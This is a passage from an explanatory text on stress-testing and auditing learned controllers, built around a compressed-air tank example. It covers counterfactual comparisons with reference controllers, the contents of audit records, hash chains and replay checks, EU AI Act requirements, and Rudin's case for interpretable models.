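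A fixed schedule can make the comparison less realistic. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, moves the surrounding cars along paths recorded from real traffic. This makes the tests reproducible, but the other cars don't react to the vehicle under test. In the tank example, demand stays at 8 at every pressure, although many air tools draw less as pressure falls. An auditor should ask which disturbances would have changed if the controller had acted differently.

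If the controller and the simulated wind draw random numbers from the same sequence, a reference that draws fewer numbers than the controller will face different gusts. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence avoids this.

### Replacing one action, or all actions from some moment on

The remaining comparison restores the state of the recorded run at a chosen minute and lets the reference act from there. The reference either takes a single action before the controller resumes or stays in control until the end of the run.

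| Minutes under the reference | First violation | Margin (bar) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minute 6 | −0.05 | Fail |
| Minute 5 only | Minute 10 | −0.05 | Fail |
| Minute 5 to the end | None | +0.03 | Pass |
| Minute 6 to the end | Minute 6 | −0.001 | Fail |
| The whole run | None | +0.70 | Pass |

Replacing the action at minute 5 adds 3 units of air and raises the next pressure by 0.3 bar. The learned controller responds to the higher reading by cutting its supply, by 1.2 units in the next minute, 0.72 in the one after that, and so on until it has withdrawn almost all the extra air. This delays the violation by four minutes but does not prevent it. Replacing any one of the earlier actions also fails to prevent the violation, which then occurs between minutes 7 and 9. Even the compressor's full output of 12 at minute 5 only postpones it to minute 11.

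The auditor may conclude from such a result that the failure didn't depend on one bad action. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) calls an altered case with the same outcome a semifactual, and one with a different outcome a counterfactual. A semifactual is more persuasive the more it differs from the original case, so the run at full output is more persuasive than the run with 3 extra units. In Gajcin's user studies, counterfactuals from a new method helped people understand an agent better than those from an older method. People rated the semifactuals highly, but the semifactuals had no significant effect on understanding.

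The handover results show that a rescue could begin no later than minute 5. At minute 6 the pressure is already below the limit, so no controller could save the run. The small margin of 0.03 bar is due to the pressure at the moment of handover, not to poor control by the reference. An operator would find the minute 5 deadline useful because the faulty gauge still reads a comfortable 6.33 bar at that point.

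### Searching for the smallest change that helps

Instead of choosing a replacement by hand, the auditor can have a program look for one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for a sequence of actions that starts from the same state as a recorded run, earns a higher total reward, and stays as close as possible to the recorded actions. They measure closeness by

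$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

where $a_i$ is a recorded action, $a'_i$ is its replacement, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each change counts in proportion to the original action, so an extra unit matters more when the controller was supplying 2 than when it was supplying 8.

The main example is a controller that sets the insulin dose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every three minutes. The reward is highest when blood glucose stays within a target range. One recorded hour earned 12.8. An alternative series of doses earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13 and obeyed a medical constraint to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. A clinician could judge whether the alternative doses make sense.

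To find such alternatives, Dong and colleagues train a second policy with a penalty proportional to $D$ at the end of each run. In a lunar-landing game, it found a better sequence for 81 per cent of the test runs, compared with 61 per cent for rerunning the original policy. When the engines had to stay off at low sideways speeds, the second policy's success rate fell to 31 per cent, so a constraint can make the method worse than rerunning the original policy. The test sets were small, with 12 landing runs and 18 insulin runs. In a summary for AIhub, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong adds that giving the penalty only once per run may provide too little feedback when runs are long, as they are in many stress tests.

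A sequence with a higher reward can still fail, so a stress-test search should also require a margin of at least zero. On the tank, adding one unit of air at minute 5 and replaying every other action as recorded passes by 0.03 bar, at a distance of 0.13. Yet adding 3 units at the same minute led to a fail when the learned controller chose the later actions, because it withdrew the extra air. A recorded list of actions does not adjust to the extra air. The smallest passing change therefore shows how little air was missing, but not how to repair the controller. Dong and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they generate alternatives with a policy that reacts to the patient's state. A report of such a search should state whether the later actions were replayed or recomputed.

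*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a repair, because it changes what the controller does every time certain inputs occur. The method divides the inputs and outputs into small cells and searches for a set of input-output pairs that caused the violation. A set counts as the cause if changing it makes the simulated system meet its requirement and changing only part of it does not. The method needs an exact, deterministic simulator but no access to the network's weights. If the search fails, the method gives a statistical level of confidence that the controller didn't cause the violation. The paper demonstrates it on a toy problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley.

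In the tank example, an engineer could change the controller's rule to supply 9 units whenever the gauge reads below 6.35 bar, and otherwise leave the rule as it is. The controller then passes the test by 0.01 bar, because the new rule applies again each time the pressure drops. But a search that changes only the controller can locate faults only there, even when the gauge is the more natural thing to repair.

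### Showing people the alternative outcome

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present action replacement as a video. Their program, COViz, forces an agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its own policy for seven steps, and shows the result alongside what the agent actually did.

They tested it on simulated motorway driving with people recruited online. Participants had to work out what each agent valued more, for instance high speed or changing lanes. Some saw COViz, and others saw bar charts that break down the reward the agent expected from its actions:

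| Explanation | Correct answers, 115 people | Correct answers, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Each person in the first study saw only one kind of explanation, while those in the second saw all three that it covered. In both studies, the combination clearly beat either explanation alone, which suggests that an alternative outcome is more useful when people also learn what the agent was trying to achieve. The results are less informative about auditing, because the participants were laypeople inferring preferences and were not asked whether an agent had met a requirement.

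Amitai and colleagues also warn that where actions vary continuously, a single changed action often makes little difference or is easy to reverse, as happens with the tank. They suggest forcing a longer sequence of actions instead. On the tank, the reference would have to take all ten actions from minute 5 to minute 14 before the learned controller could resume and still pass. Even then, it would pass only because the test ends at minute 20, just before the pressure would cross the limit again.

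### A changed action and a better one

All these comparisons begin with a difference between actions, but treating a large difference as a discovery can be misleading. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) shows this with a robot that takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty, so the camera image doesn't show which is correct and the robot has to remember.

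The researchers gave a fixed policy two different histories that ended in an identical present, with the same random seed, and compared the actions. They then checked whether each action moved towards the correct tray for its history. The action changed in all 64 pairs of histories. The choice of tray was correct 73 per cent of the time, but it was correct for both histories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. At a later stage of another task, swapping blocks between trays, the action changed in all 24 pairs but the chosen tray changed in none. The same policy had completed 20 of 20 and 19 of 20 ordinary trials of the two tasks, so neither a good success rate nor a changed action showed that it was using its memory properly.

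The gap between the controller's action and the reference's likewise shows only that the two differ. To say which action was better, the auditor needs a separate standard, and she can use the pass rule. In the tank example, she can defend the reference's extra 3 units because the rerun has a larger margin.

In the robot experiments, when the researchers replaced the robot's history early in a run, its next movements favoured neither tray, but all 24 continuations later went to the tray in the new history. The largest visible gap may therefore appear well after the moment that decided the outcome. On a physical robot, changing the random seed moved the joints about nine times as much as swapping the memory did, so an auditor should measure how much actions vary between identical runs before interpreting a gap.

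### Choosing the reference

The installed controller is the natural first choice of reference, because operators know it and it has a service record. Bezold and colleagues chose it for their compressed-air study, but its logic is proprietary, so they could compare only its recorded behaviour. Nobody outside the supplier could find out what it would have done in a state the learned controller reached, or rerun it with a broken sensor. Its pressure curve also comes from a real factory, while the learned controller's comes from a simulator, so the difference between the curves includes any simulator error.

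The study also illustrates an objection to the whole approach: a learned controller may differ from the reference because it is better. The learned controller saved energy mainly by holding the pressure lower than the installed one did, so counting every departure from the installed controller as a fault would have penalized the improvement. This is a good reason not to use the action gap as a score, but the comparison is still useful. Lower pressure saves energy on an ordinary day but leaves less in reserve when demand jumps, so stress tests should focus on that difference.

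A fair reference should also use no more information than the learned controller has. The developer could reasonably object that the tank's reference has a demand meter, so the auditor can add a reference that reads only the faulty gauge but responds twice as strongly, $u = 5 + 8\,(7 - y)$. Doubling the response already turned the fail into a pass in an earlier rerun, so the missing meter doesn't excuse the failure. In the recorded states, this reference would supply 1.2 units less air than the learned controller at minute 0 and 3 units more at minute 20, so a reader who looked only at the start would see the more successful controller supplying less air.

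A weak reference makes any controller look good. A reference that responded half as strongly as the learned controller would fail the tank test by 0.78 bar, so beating it would prove very little. The auditor should settle on the reference and its settings before the tests, and check that it can pass most of them.

The previous version of a retrained controller can also serve as the reference, and matched-state comparisons may work best with it. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by the self-driving company Waymo in which errors on recorded data tracked failures in simulated driving within one family of models, but not across different designs. If the same holds for industrial controllers, a growing gap between two versions of one network is worth investigating, but a gap between a network and a classical formula needs a rerun before anyone interprets it.

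### One row per scenario

An auditor with hundreds of scenarios needs comparisons she can scan, such as a table with one row per scenario. Each row can give the learned controller's verdict and margin, the largest action gap in the recorded states, when that gap occurred, and the result when the reference runs the scenario. The five rows below use the tank, its 20-minute test and the reference with the demand meter. A positive gap means the reference would have supplied more air than the learned controller did, within the compressor's limits.

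| Scenario | Verdict | Margin (bar) | Largest action gap | Time of gap | Result under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 8, gauge accurate | Pass | +0.25 | +3 | Every minute | Pass, +1.00 |
| Demand 8, gauge 0.3 bar too high | Fail | −0.05 | +3 | Every minute | Pass, +0.70 |
| Demand 5, gauge 1.2 bar too high | Fail | −0.20 | 0 | None | Fail, −0.20 |
| Demand 13, gauge accurate | Fail | −2.34 | +7 | Minute 0 | Fail, −1.00 |
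| Demand 5, demand meter stuck at zero | Pass | +1.00 | −5 | Every minute | Fail, −0.25 |

The row where the learned controller fails and the reference passes deserves attention first, because the developer can probably fix the cause. When the gauge reads 1.2 bar too high, the two controllers take the same action every minute and both fail, so agreement with a trusted controller does not prove safety. At a demand of 13, no controller could pass because the compressor cannot keep up. The learned controller still does worse than necessary, because it starts at 5 units instead of 12.

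In the last row, the controllers disagree strongly and the learned one is right. It passes because it never relied on the demand meter. Sorting the table by action gap would put this row near the top and the double failure at the bottom. Amitai and Amir instead give little weight to a disagreement if the two agents soon end up in equally good positions, as when one overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right. In a study of 74 people who watched agents play the game Frogger, viewers picked the better player more often from videos of disagreements ranked this way than from separate highlights of each agent. Disagreements in a stress test can similarly be ranked by the difference between the two margins, and the auditor can then use the action gap to find where in the trace to start reading.

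## What the audit record contains and how it is checked

The audit record is the set of files behind each row in a table of verdicts, margins and action gaps. It holds the test's inputs, trace, verdict and explanation artefacts, so an auditor can check the reported results instead of relying on the developer's word. A good record lets someone who was not involved in the test repeat it and get the same result. No published standard seems to specify such a record for learned controllers, but safety guidance and European law call for many of its parts.

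### Six stages of evidence

The most detailed demands come from AMLAS-RL, the method in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a written argument that ties the evidence to a safety claim:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the controller |
| Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can build to |
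| Data management | Data requirements and their justification, a training plan, an internal test plan, a verification plan |
| Model learning | The trained model, a development log that includes the reward function, internal test results |
| Model verification | Verification results and a verification log |
| Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Stress tests are mainly part of model verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't access it while they build the controller, so they can't train it on the tests.

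The running example is a simulated delivery vehicle. In at least 60 per cent of missions, it must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It may spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 steps | 7.56% |
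| Verification, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 missions that start near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle fails the last test, although nothing in the random missions had suggested it would. The method therefore requires the team to return to the data management stage and rethink its plans.

An auditor can conclude little from the summary figures in this example. With 500 missions, chance can move the success rate by about 4 percentage points either way, so 60.8 per cent doesn't establish that the vehicle meets its 60 per cent requirement. The shortfall in the last test could also be due to chance. The time limit applies to each mission, but the results give only averages, and an average of 15.5 steps could include many missions above 20. A collision rate of 7.56 per cent would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 missions, which is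 not a whole number. With the trace of every mission, an auditor could resolve the questions about the time limit and the collision rate in minutes.

The auditor would also need the pass rule as the program ran it. The published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and for a collision. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions to pass. The results suggest that the error is only in the paper, but she cannot confirm this from the paper alone.

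### What regulators ask for

EASA wants users, organisations and authorities to understand a system, and one audit record could serve all three if it opened with a summary. A plant operator might read only as far as the line about the faulty gauge, while an authority could go on to read the trace.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems much like other products with safety rules. Its main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. For high-risk systems, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation of the system's purpose, design, data, tests and risk management. Annex IV also requires test logs and dated, signed test reports. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use that output properly.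 Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that these duties come without concrete technical requirements. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) therefore translate them into checks that an assessor can carry out, in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. Their list includes stress tests under extreme loads, tamper-evident logs, version control, and explanations of individual outputs by recognised techniques such as feature attribution. They present the list as a reusable reference, not a prescription, and cite a manual for auditors for both the stress tests and the explanations.

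None of these texts requires an explanation for each test verdict. AMLAS-RL comes closest with its log of erroneous behaviour, which must cover sequences of states and may help engineers find the state and action that led directly to a fault. But that log concerns failures in the deployed system, and a routine pass needs no entry. Article 13 concerns outputs in use. A developer may still choose explanations as the easiest way to make the required documentation understandable. This could change when European standards bodies finish the detailed standards meant to accompany the Act.

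Many learned controllers will fall outside these duties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, or if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Annex III includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that only keeps a factory's air tools running is probably not high-risk, but one that keeps the compressed-air tank from bursting could be. The Act affects cars and aircraft mostly through their own approval laws.

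The start date for the high-risk duties has also changed. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) and *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) both give it as August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

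### The fields of a record

A record should contain enough detail for someone who has never met the developer to rebuild the run. For the failed tank test, it could look like this, with invented details where the example so far has none:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | $u = 5 + 4\,(7 - y)$, limited to 0–12; version 1.0; hash of the file |
| Simulator | Tank model 1.0, one-minute steps, 64-bit numbers; hash of the file |
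| Machine and software | Processor, operating system, library versions |
| Scenario | Pressure 7 bar at the start, demand 8, gauge 0.3 bar too high, 20 minutes |
| Random key | None, because nothing in the run is random |
| Pass rule | True pressure at least 6.0 bar at every minute from 0 to 20 |
| Reason for the limit | Air tools need 5.8 bar (data sheet); pipes lose up to 0.2 bar (site measurement) |
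| Trace | 21 rows at full precision |
| Verdict and margin | Fail, −0.04996 bar at minute 20 |
| Annotated plot | Whole run, pressure axis from 5 to 8 bar; close-up of minutes 3 to 9 |
| Sensitivity map | −4 per bar at every minute; step 0.01 bar, scaled to a range of 1 bar |
| Comparison | Reference $u = d + 4\,(7 - y)$ supplies 3 units more every minute and passes by 0.70 bar |
| Known limits | Constant demand and gauge error; nobody has compared the model with a real tank |

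The record includes hashes, which are fingerprints of the files, because a developer can edit a controller and forget to change its version number. It also identifies the machine, because the same program can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. Software can collect much of this without extra work for the developer. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe a program that runs alongside model training and stores hashes of the data and the finished model, a list of software packages, and details of the graphics processor and operating system.

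The record should include the settings used to produce each artefact, because they can change what the reader sees. An auditor who gets a sensitivity of −3 where the record lists −4 needs to know whether the controller changed or only the step size.

An entry in the field for known limits is more useful if it names a condition that somebody could test. For the tank, an obvious condition to test next is a gauge whose error grows over time. It is easy to fill the field instead with phrases that fit any test, such as "results may differ in practice".

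### Where the limit comes from

The tank run fails with a limit of 6.0 bar and would pass with a limit of 5.9, so the auditor needs to know why the developer chose 6.0. Paul and Nandy faced this problem when they wrote automatic compliance checks for generative AI. The AI Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness but supplies no number. Their solution calculates the limit from declared inputs:

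$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\; \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the performance the provider claims in its documentation, $\delta$ is the largest acceptable shortfall from that claim, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum from an outside source such as a published benchmark. The program checks that the system meets the limit and that the limit is no lower than the floor. It stores all the inputs with their sources, so an assessor can dispute any of them.

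Suppose the tank's supplier claims that the pressure stays above 6.3 bar during gauge faults, and the factory accepts a shortfall of 0.2 bar. The limit is then 6.1 bar, because that is higher than the 6.0 bar the tools require. The failed run misses this limit by 0.15 bar. The formula's drawback is that a more cautious claim makes the test easier. A supplier who had claimed only 6.1 bar would face a limit of 6.0 bar. Paul and Nandy also acknowledge that their own limits still depend on expert judgement.

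Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give the justification a fixed place in the file. They build on OSCAL, a machine-readable format from the US standards institute NIST for describing security checks and their results. US authorities already require it from companies that supply cloud services to government. The proposal adds 16 fields for AI. Some hold the measure, the limit and the comparison between them. Others record the risk that the check addresses, the reason for the limit, the criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and any consultation behind the choice. One file can refer to several laws and standards, so a company would not have to write up the same evidence separately for each.

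Their demonstration on a credit-scoring model shows that such a field is useful but can easily be filled with a weak reason. One check requires that the share of favourable outcomes for one gender be at least 0.8 of the share for the other. The stated reason is the Four-Fifths Rule, an American guideline on hiring, but the example concerns lending under European law. An auditor can challenge that reason because it is in the file. The paper gives no reason for the looser limit of 0.5 that it applies to age.

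A file can also pass the program's structure check when its results don't agree. Here, the gender check passes with a ratio of 0.818, but the paper also reports favourable outcomes for 35.16 per cent of women and 27.68 per cent of men, which gives a ratio of 0.787 and would fail. These figures may come from different data, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The demonstrations cover credit scoring and medical images but no controllers or time series, so a stress-test record would need further fields for the trace and scenario. The paper discloses that Cilla Ugarte also founded the company that develops the software. The general idea still seems sound, since an auditor with 500 records could have a program list every test that lacks a justified limit.

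### Binding the parts together

Someone could edit a completed record, so the auditor needs a way to detect changes. The usual tool is a hash function, such as the standard SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit in a trace gives a very different SHA-256 fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

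A chain of hashes also protects the order and completeness of a series of files. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a ledger of training events uses the rule

$$h_0 = H(\text{init}), \qquad h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, \text{payload}_t)$$

where $H$ is SHA-256 and the double bar means that the program joins the previous hash to the next entry before hashing both together. A toy version shows the effect. Let each new hash be the remainder after dividing ten times the previous hash plus the next entry by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 42, 17 and 65 give the hashes 42, 49 and 70. If someone changes the first entry to 43, the hashes become 43, 59 and 73, so the last hash reveals a change to the first file. The toy function is far too simple for real use, because anyone could find other entries that also end in 70.

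For a stress test, the whole procedure could run as follows:

1. The developer hashes every file in the record: controller, simulator, scenario, pass rule, trace and artefacts.
2. She chains the hashes and gives the last one to the auditor, so that she can't quietly rebuild the chain later.
3. The auditor recomputes all the hashes from the files.
4. She starts the simulator in the recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions and compares every row with the trace.
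5. She feeds the recorded observations to the controller, in order, and compares its actions with the recorded ones.
6. She applies the pass rule to the trace and compares the verdict and margin.
7. She regenerates the artefacts with the stored settings and compares the numbers behind them. The image files may differ because of something as trivial as a font.

The fifth step, rerunning the controller, is easy to leave out, but only it connects the trace to the controller under test. The replay check in *Auditability Is Not One Property* feeds the recorded actions to the simulator, which establishes that they lead to the recorded states. That check would succeed even if a person had typed the actions in by hand.

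The hash check and the replay catch different kinds of dishonesty. If the developer changes the tank's recorded final pressure from 5.95 to 6.01 bar, the hashes no longer match. If she also recomputes the hashes before handing over the record, the replay reveals the change because the simulator still produces 5.95. But if she reruns the test with a smaller gauge error that the controller can handle, neither check detects the substitution, because the pass is genuine, the hashes match and the replay gives the same result. To catch this, the auditor needs to know which scenario the developer had agreed to run.

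### What a perfect replay does not certify

*Auditability Is Not One Property*, published in September 2026, tests such checks on eight small neural networks for each of two textbook control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. All of the roughly 2.9 million replayed steps matched the record exactly. The paper also tests for tampering by changing a reward in the first entry of a copied trace. The checking program rejected the copy at that entry, but this was an easy case because the chain had not been recomputed to hide the change.

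The ledger also stores fingerprints of the network's weights before and after each training step. A matching chain doesn't prove that the logging program recorded accurate data or that the training took place as claimed, and it doesn't explain why the network acts as it does.

The paper therefore divides auditability into six properties and measures each separately:

| Property | What the test measures | What a good result leaves open |
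|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Valid hashes and exact replay | Why the controller acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Exact recovery of a compressed trace | How the policy works |
| Rule coverage | Share of new states that the extracted rules cover | Whether the policy is correct |
| Behavioural agreement | How often two policies choose the same action | Whether they share an underlying strategy |
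| Composition quality | Results when a program combines the rules of several policies | Whether it combines them in the best way |
| Value-model reliability | Accuracy of predicted returns | Whether combining policies by those predictions works |

The most important result for explanation artefacts is that two networks can yield matching rules yet often choose different actions. A program extracted the rules from the traces by dividing each measurement of the cart and pole into four ranges and recording which action each network usually took in every combination of ranges. For two of the networks, the rules agreed in all 77 combinations that both sets covered. On 10,000 new states, however, these networks chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, about what choosing at random between the two possible actions would give.

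The ranges may be so coarse that two networks can follow the same rule on average and still differ in most individual states. Whatever the cause, a summary of a controller can predict its next actions poorly even when the summary comes from an authentic, perfectly replayed trace. An auditor should therefore check a sensitivity map or a set of rules against the controller's actions in new states, even when the hashes match. The evidence comes from one author, two simple tasks and one set of hardware and software, but one clear counterexample is enough to support this conclusion.

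An early version of the ledger included in its hash a label that had no effect on training, so two identical runs received different fingerprints. The fix was to hash only the fields that affected training. Similarly, the hash that identifies a stress-test run should exclude the date the report was printed, or every repetition will look like a different test.

### Missing runs and a third outcome

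A developer could run 200 scenarios, submit only the 190 that passed, and still provide an excellent record for each one. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) therefore distinguishes coverage, whether the record includes every run, from sufficiency, whether the stored evidence is enough to recompute a claim. Its system checks experiments in which AI agents buy and sell in a simulated hotel market, but both ideas also apply to stress tests.

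They define sufficiency precisely. Let $\phi_E(\tau)$ be the evidence $E$ that remains from a run $\tau$, and let $c(\tau)$ be the truth about a claim. The evidence is sufficient if

$$\phi_E(\tau_1) = \phi_E(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2)$$

for every pair of possible runs. In other words, two runs that leave the same evidence must never differ on the claim.

A record containing only the tank's gauge readings and the controller's actions would fail this condition. In the failed run, the tank starts at 7.0 bar and the gauge reads 0.3 bar too high. If the tank instead started at 7.3 bar with an accurate gauge, the readings and actions would be identical in every minute, but the pressure would settle at 6.25 bar and the controller would pass. No analysis of this record could tell the two runs apart, so the record also needs to include the true pressure.

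The developer signs a manifest, a list of all planned runs, before the experiment begins so that coverage can be checked. Zhu and Chang tried this with 30 runs. When they withheld the final record of one run, the system reported coverage as inconclusive and blocked the summary of results. The other 29 records were still enough to confirm that the two groups in the experiment had followed the same protocol. When they instead withheld the private data behind the results, coverage passed but all the economic claims became inconclusive.

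This third outcome, alongside pass and invalid, would be useful in a safety audit. If a developer commits to 200 scenarios and one trace is missing, an auditor has no grounds to fail the controller on that scenario, but she can't accept the claim that it passed all 200. Without the third outcome, she would have to guess whether the missing run was a pass or a fail.

The checks added only 0.021 per cent to the AI models' running time and about 10 kilobytes of storage for each transaction. The system detected all 11 planted faults and raised no false alarm on eight harmless changes. However, Zhu and Chang designed these cases themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system detects faults that nobody anticipated.

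Audit rules fixed in advance may still be ambiguous. Zhu and Chang asked a language model to read their specification and predict the system's verdicts on the 11 faults, and it got only three right. The trial departed from their planned procedure and used one model, so the model may have misread the specification. But they also found that the text didn't state whether a fault occurred before or after the developer had committed the evidence.

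A signed manifest also can't reveal runs that took place before it was signed. A developer could try 1,000 scenarios in private and list only the 200 that her controller passes. Having the auditor draw the scenarios, or at least the random key, prevents this. Who holds the signing keys also matters. In Zhu and Chang's trial, one operator held all of them, so the roles were separate only in the software.

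### Replays on a different machine

Exact replay requires the auditor's computer to do arithmetic the same way the developer's did. Computers round most fractions, so the order of the steps can affect the last digits. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A neural network adds up thousands of products, and different processors may add them in different orders.

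How much this matters depends on the plant. In the tank, small differences in pressure soon disappear. In a system where differences double at every step, a discrepancy of one ten-millionth grows to more than 1 after 24 steps. A controller that chooses between separate actions, such as switching a compressor on or off, can also turn a tiny difference into a large one when it is close to the switching point.

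*Auditability Is Not One Property* requires exact equality of 32-bit numbers and does not test replay on other hardware, so its perfect replay score doesn't predict how replay will go on an auditor's own machine. The auditor could require exact equality on the machine named in the record and allow a small tolerance on others, fixed before the rerun. With a tolerance of 0.01 bar, the 20-minute tank test still clearly fails, but the six-minute version is so close to the limit that its result on another machine should count as inconclusive. Zhu and Chang's system follows a similar rule and gives no verdict when the limit lies within the numerical uncertainty of the result.

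A mismatch is worth investigating even when the verdict stays the same. It may come from harmless rounding, a different library version, or a retrained controller. If the traces agree at first and then drift apart gradually, rounding is the more likely cause. A large difference in the first row points to a different file.

### Controllers that suppliers keep secret

Suppliers may refuse to release a controller's weights because a competitor could copy them. The auditor can still use the tank's simulator and trace to replay the recorded actions, confirm the pressures, apply the pass rule and redraw the plot. Without the weights, she can't confirm that the actions came from this controller or regenerate the sensitivity map. Her report should mark the verdict on the trace as confirmed and the link to the controller as inconclusive.

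An auditor who does not have the weights can still make some checks. If the supplier gives her a hash of the weights before the test, she can later ask the plant operator to hash the installed file and compare the two. The supplier could also let her send observations to the controller without seeing inside it, or run the replay while she watches. Both arrangements depend on the supplier running the file with that hash. The supplier could remove that dependence by giving the weights to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement.

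Hashing a short secret requires more care than hashing weights. An auditor who draws hidden scenarios from a random seed might publish the seed's hash beforehand, so that outsiders can later confirm she never changed the seed. But a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a developer could hash each one until a hash matched. Zhu and Chang avoid this problem for buyers' private prices by mixing in a fresh 32-byte random number, which they keep encrypted along with the price. The auditor could do the same and publish the seed and the random number after giving her verdict.

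### A sound record of a poor test

All these steps check only whether the record is authentic and complete. A developer could prepare a flawless record of the five-minute tank test, which the controller passes only because the test stops too soon. Paul and Nandy similarly warn that a pass from their own system certifies only the criteria that somebody wrote into it.

The record can make a poor choice easier to notice if the developer must justify the scenario as well as the limit. She would have to explain why she stopped the test after five minutes, and she could not truthfully write that the pressure had settled, because her own plot shows that it had not. A reason such as "gauge alarms alert the operator within five minutes" might be acceptable, and an auditor could ask to see the alarm tested.

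Scenarios that nobody thought of are harder for an auditor to question, because the manifest has no entry for them. The delivery vehicle's weakness near obstacles was discovered because a separate team had planned missions that started near obstacles. An auditor can compare the manifest with a list of the plant's known faults and operating limits, and ask why any of them has no test.

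## The case for controllers that can be read or proved safe

People who want a readable or provably safe controller hope to cover untested scenarios, because a known rule also determines what the controller does in them.

The compressed-air tank shows how much this can achieve, since its stand-in controller, $u = 5 + 4\,(7 - y)$, is already readable. Let $b$ be the amount by which the gauge reads too high (zero or more) and $d$ the demand. Putting the controller's formula into the tank's equation gives

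$$x(t+1) = 0.6\,x(t) + 3.3 - 0.4\,b - 0.1\,d$$

If the pressure is at least 6 bar now and $b + (d-5)/4$ is at most 1, the pressure is also at least 6 bar a minute later. The compressor's limits don't interfere, because the controller never asks for more than 9 units under these conditions. An engineer can repeat this step for any number of minutes, even if the gauge error and the demand change every minute, as long as the sum stays at most 1. The proof therefore covers infinitely many scenarios and, unlike a test, can't miss a failure by stopping too early. The sum for the failed run is 1.05, so she would have known before any test that the guarantee didn't cover it.

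### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which.

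A surrogate can also match the original model's outputs for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, a surrogate for a compressor controller might use the time of day even though the controller responds to demand, which peaks every morning. A developer looking for a fault then has to troubleshoot both the controller and the surrogate.

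The argument is strongest against surrogates, which are models that imitate the controller. An annotated plot doesn't imitate the controller, and an exact derivative describes the policy itself, though only near one state. Rudin suggests calling imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that label could easily be used in an audit record.

She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with naturally meaningful inputs. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

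These examples are all prediction tasks, and none involves a feedback loop. Industrial controllers mostly have meaningful inputs such as pressure and temperature, so the argument may well apply to them too, but someone has to show this for each machine.

### Surrogates that describe and surrogates that replace

If the developer installs a surrogate in place of the network, the surrogate's errors still matter, but its disagreements with the network no longer mislead anyone. The surrogate is now the controller, and an auditor can test it directly.

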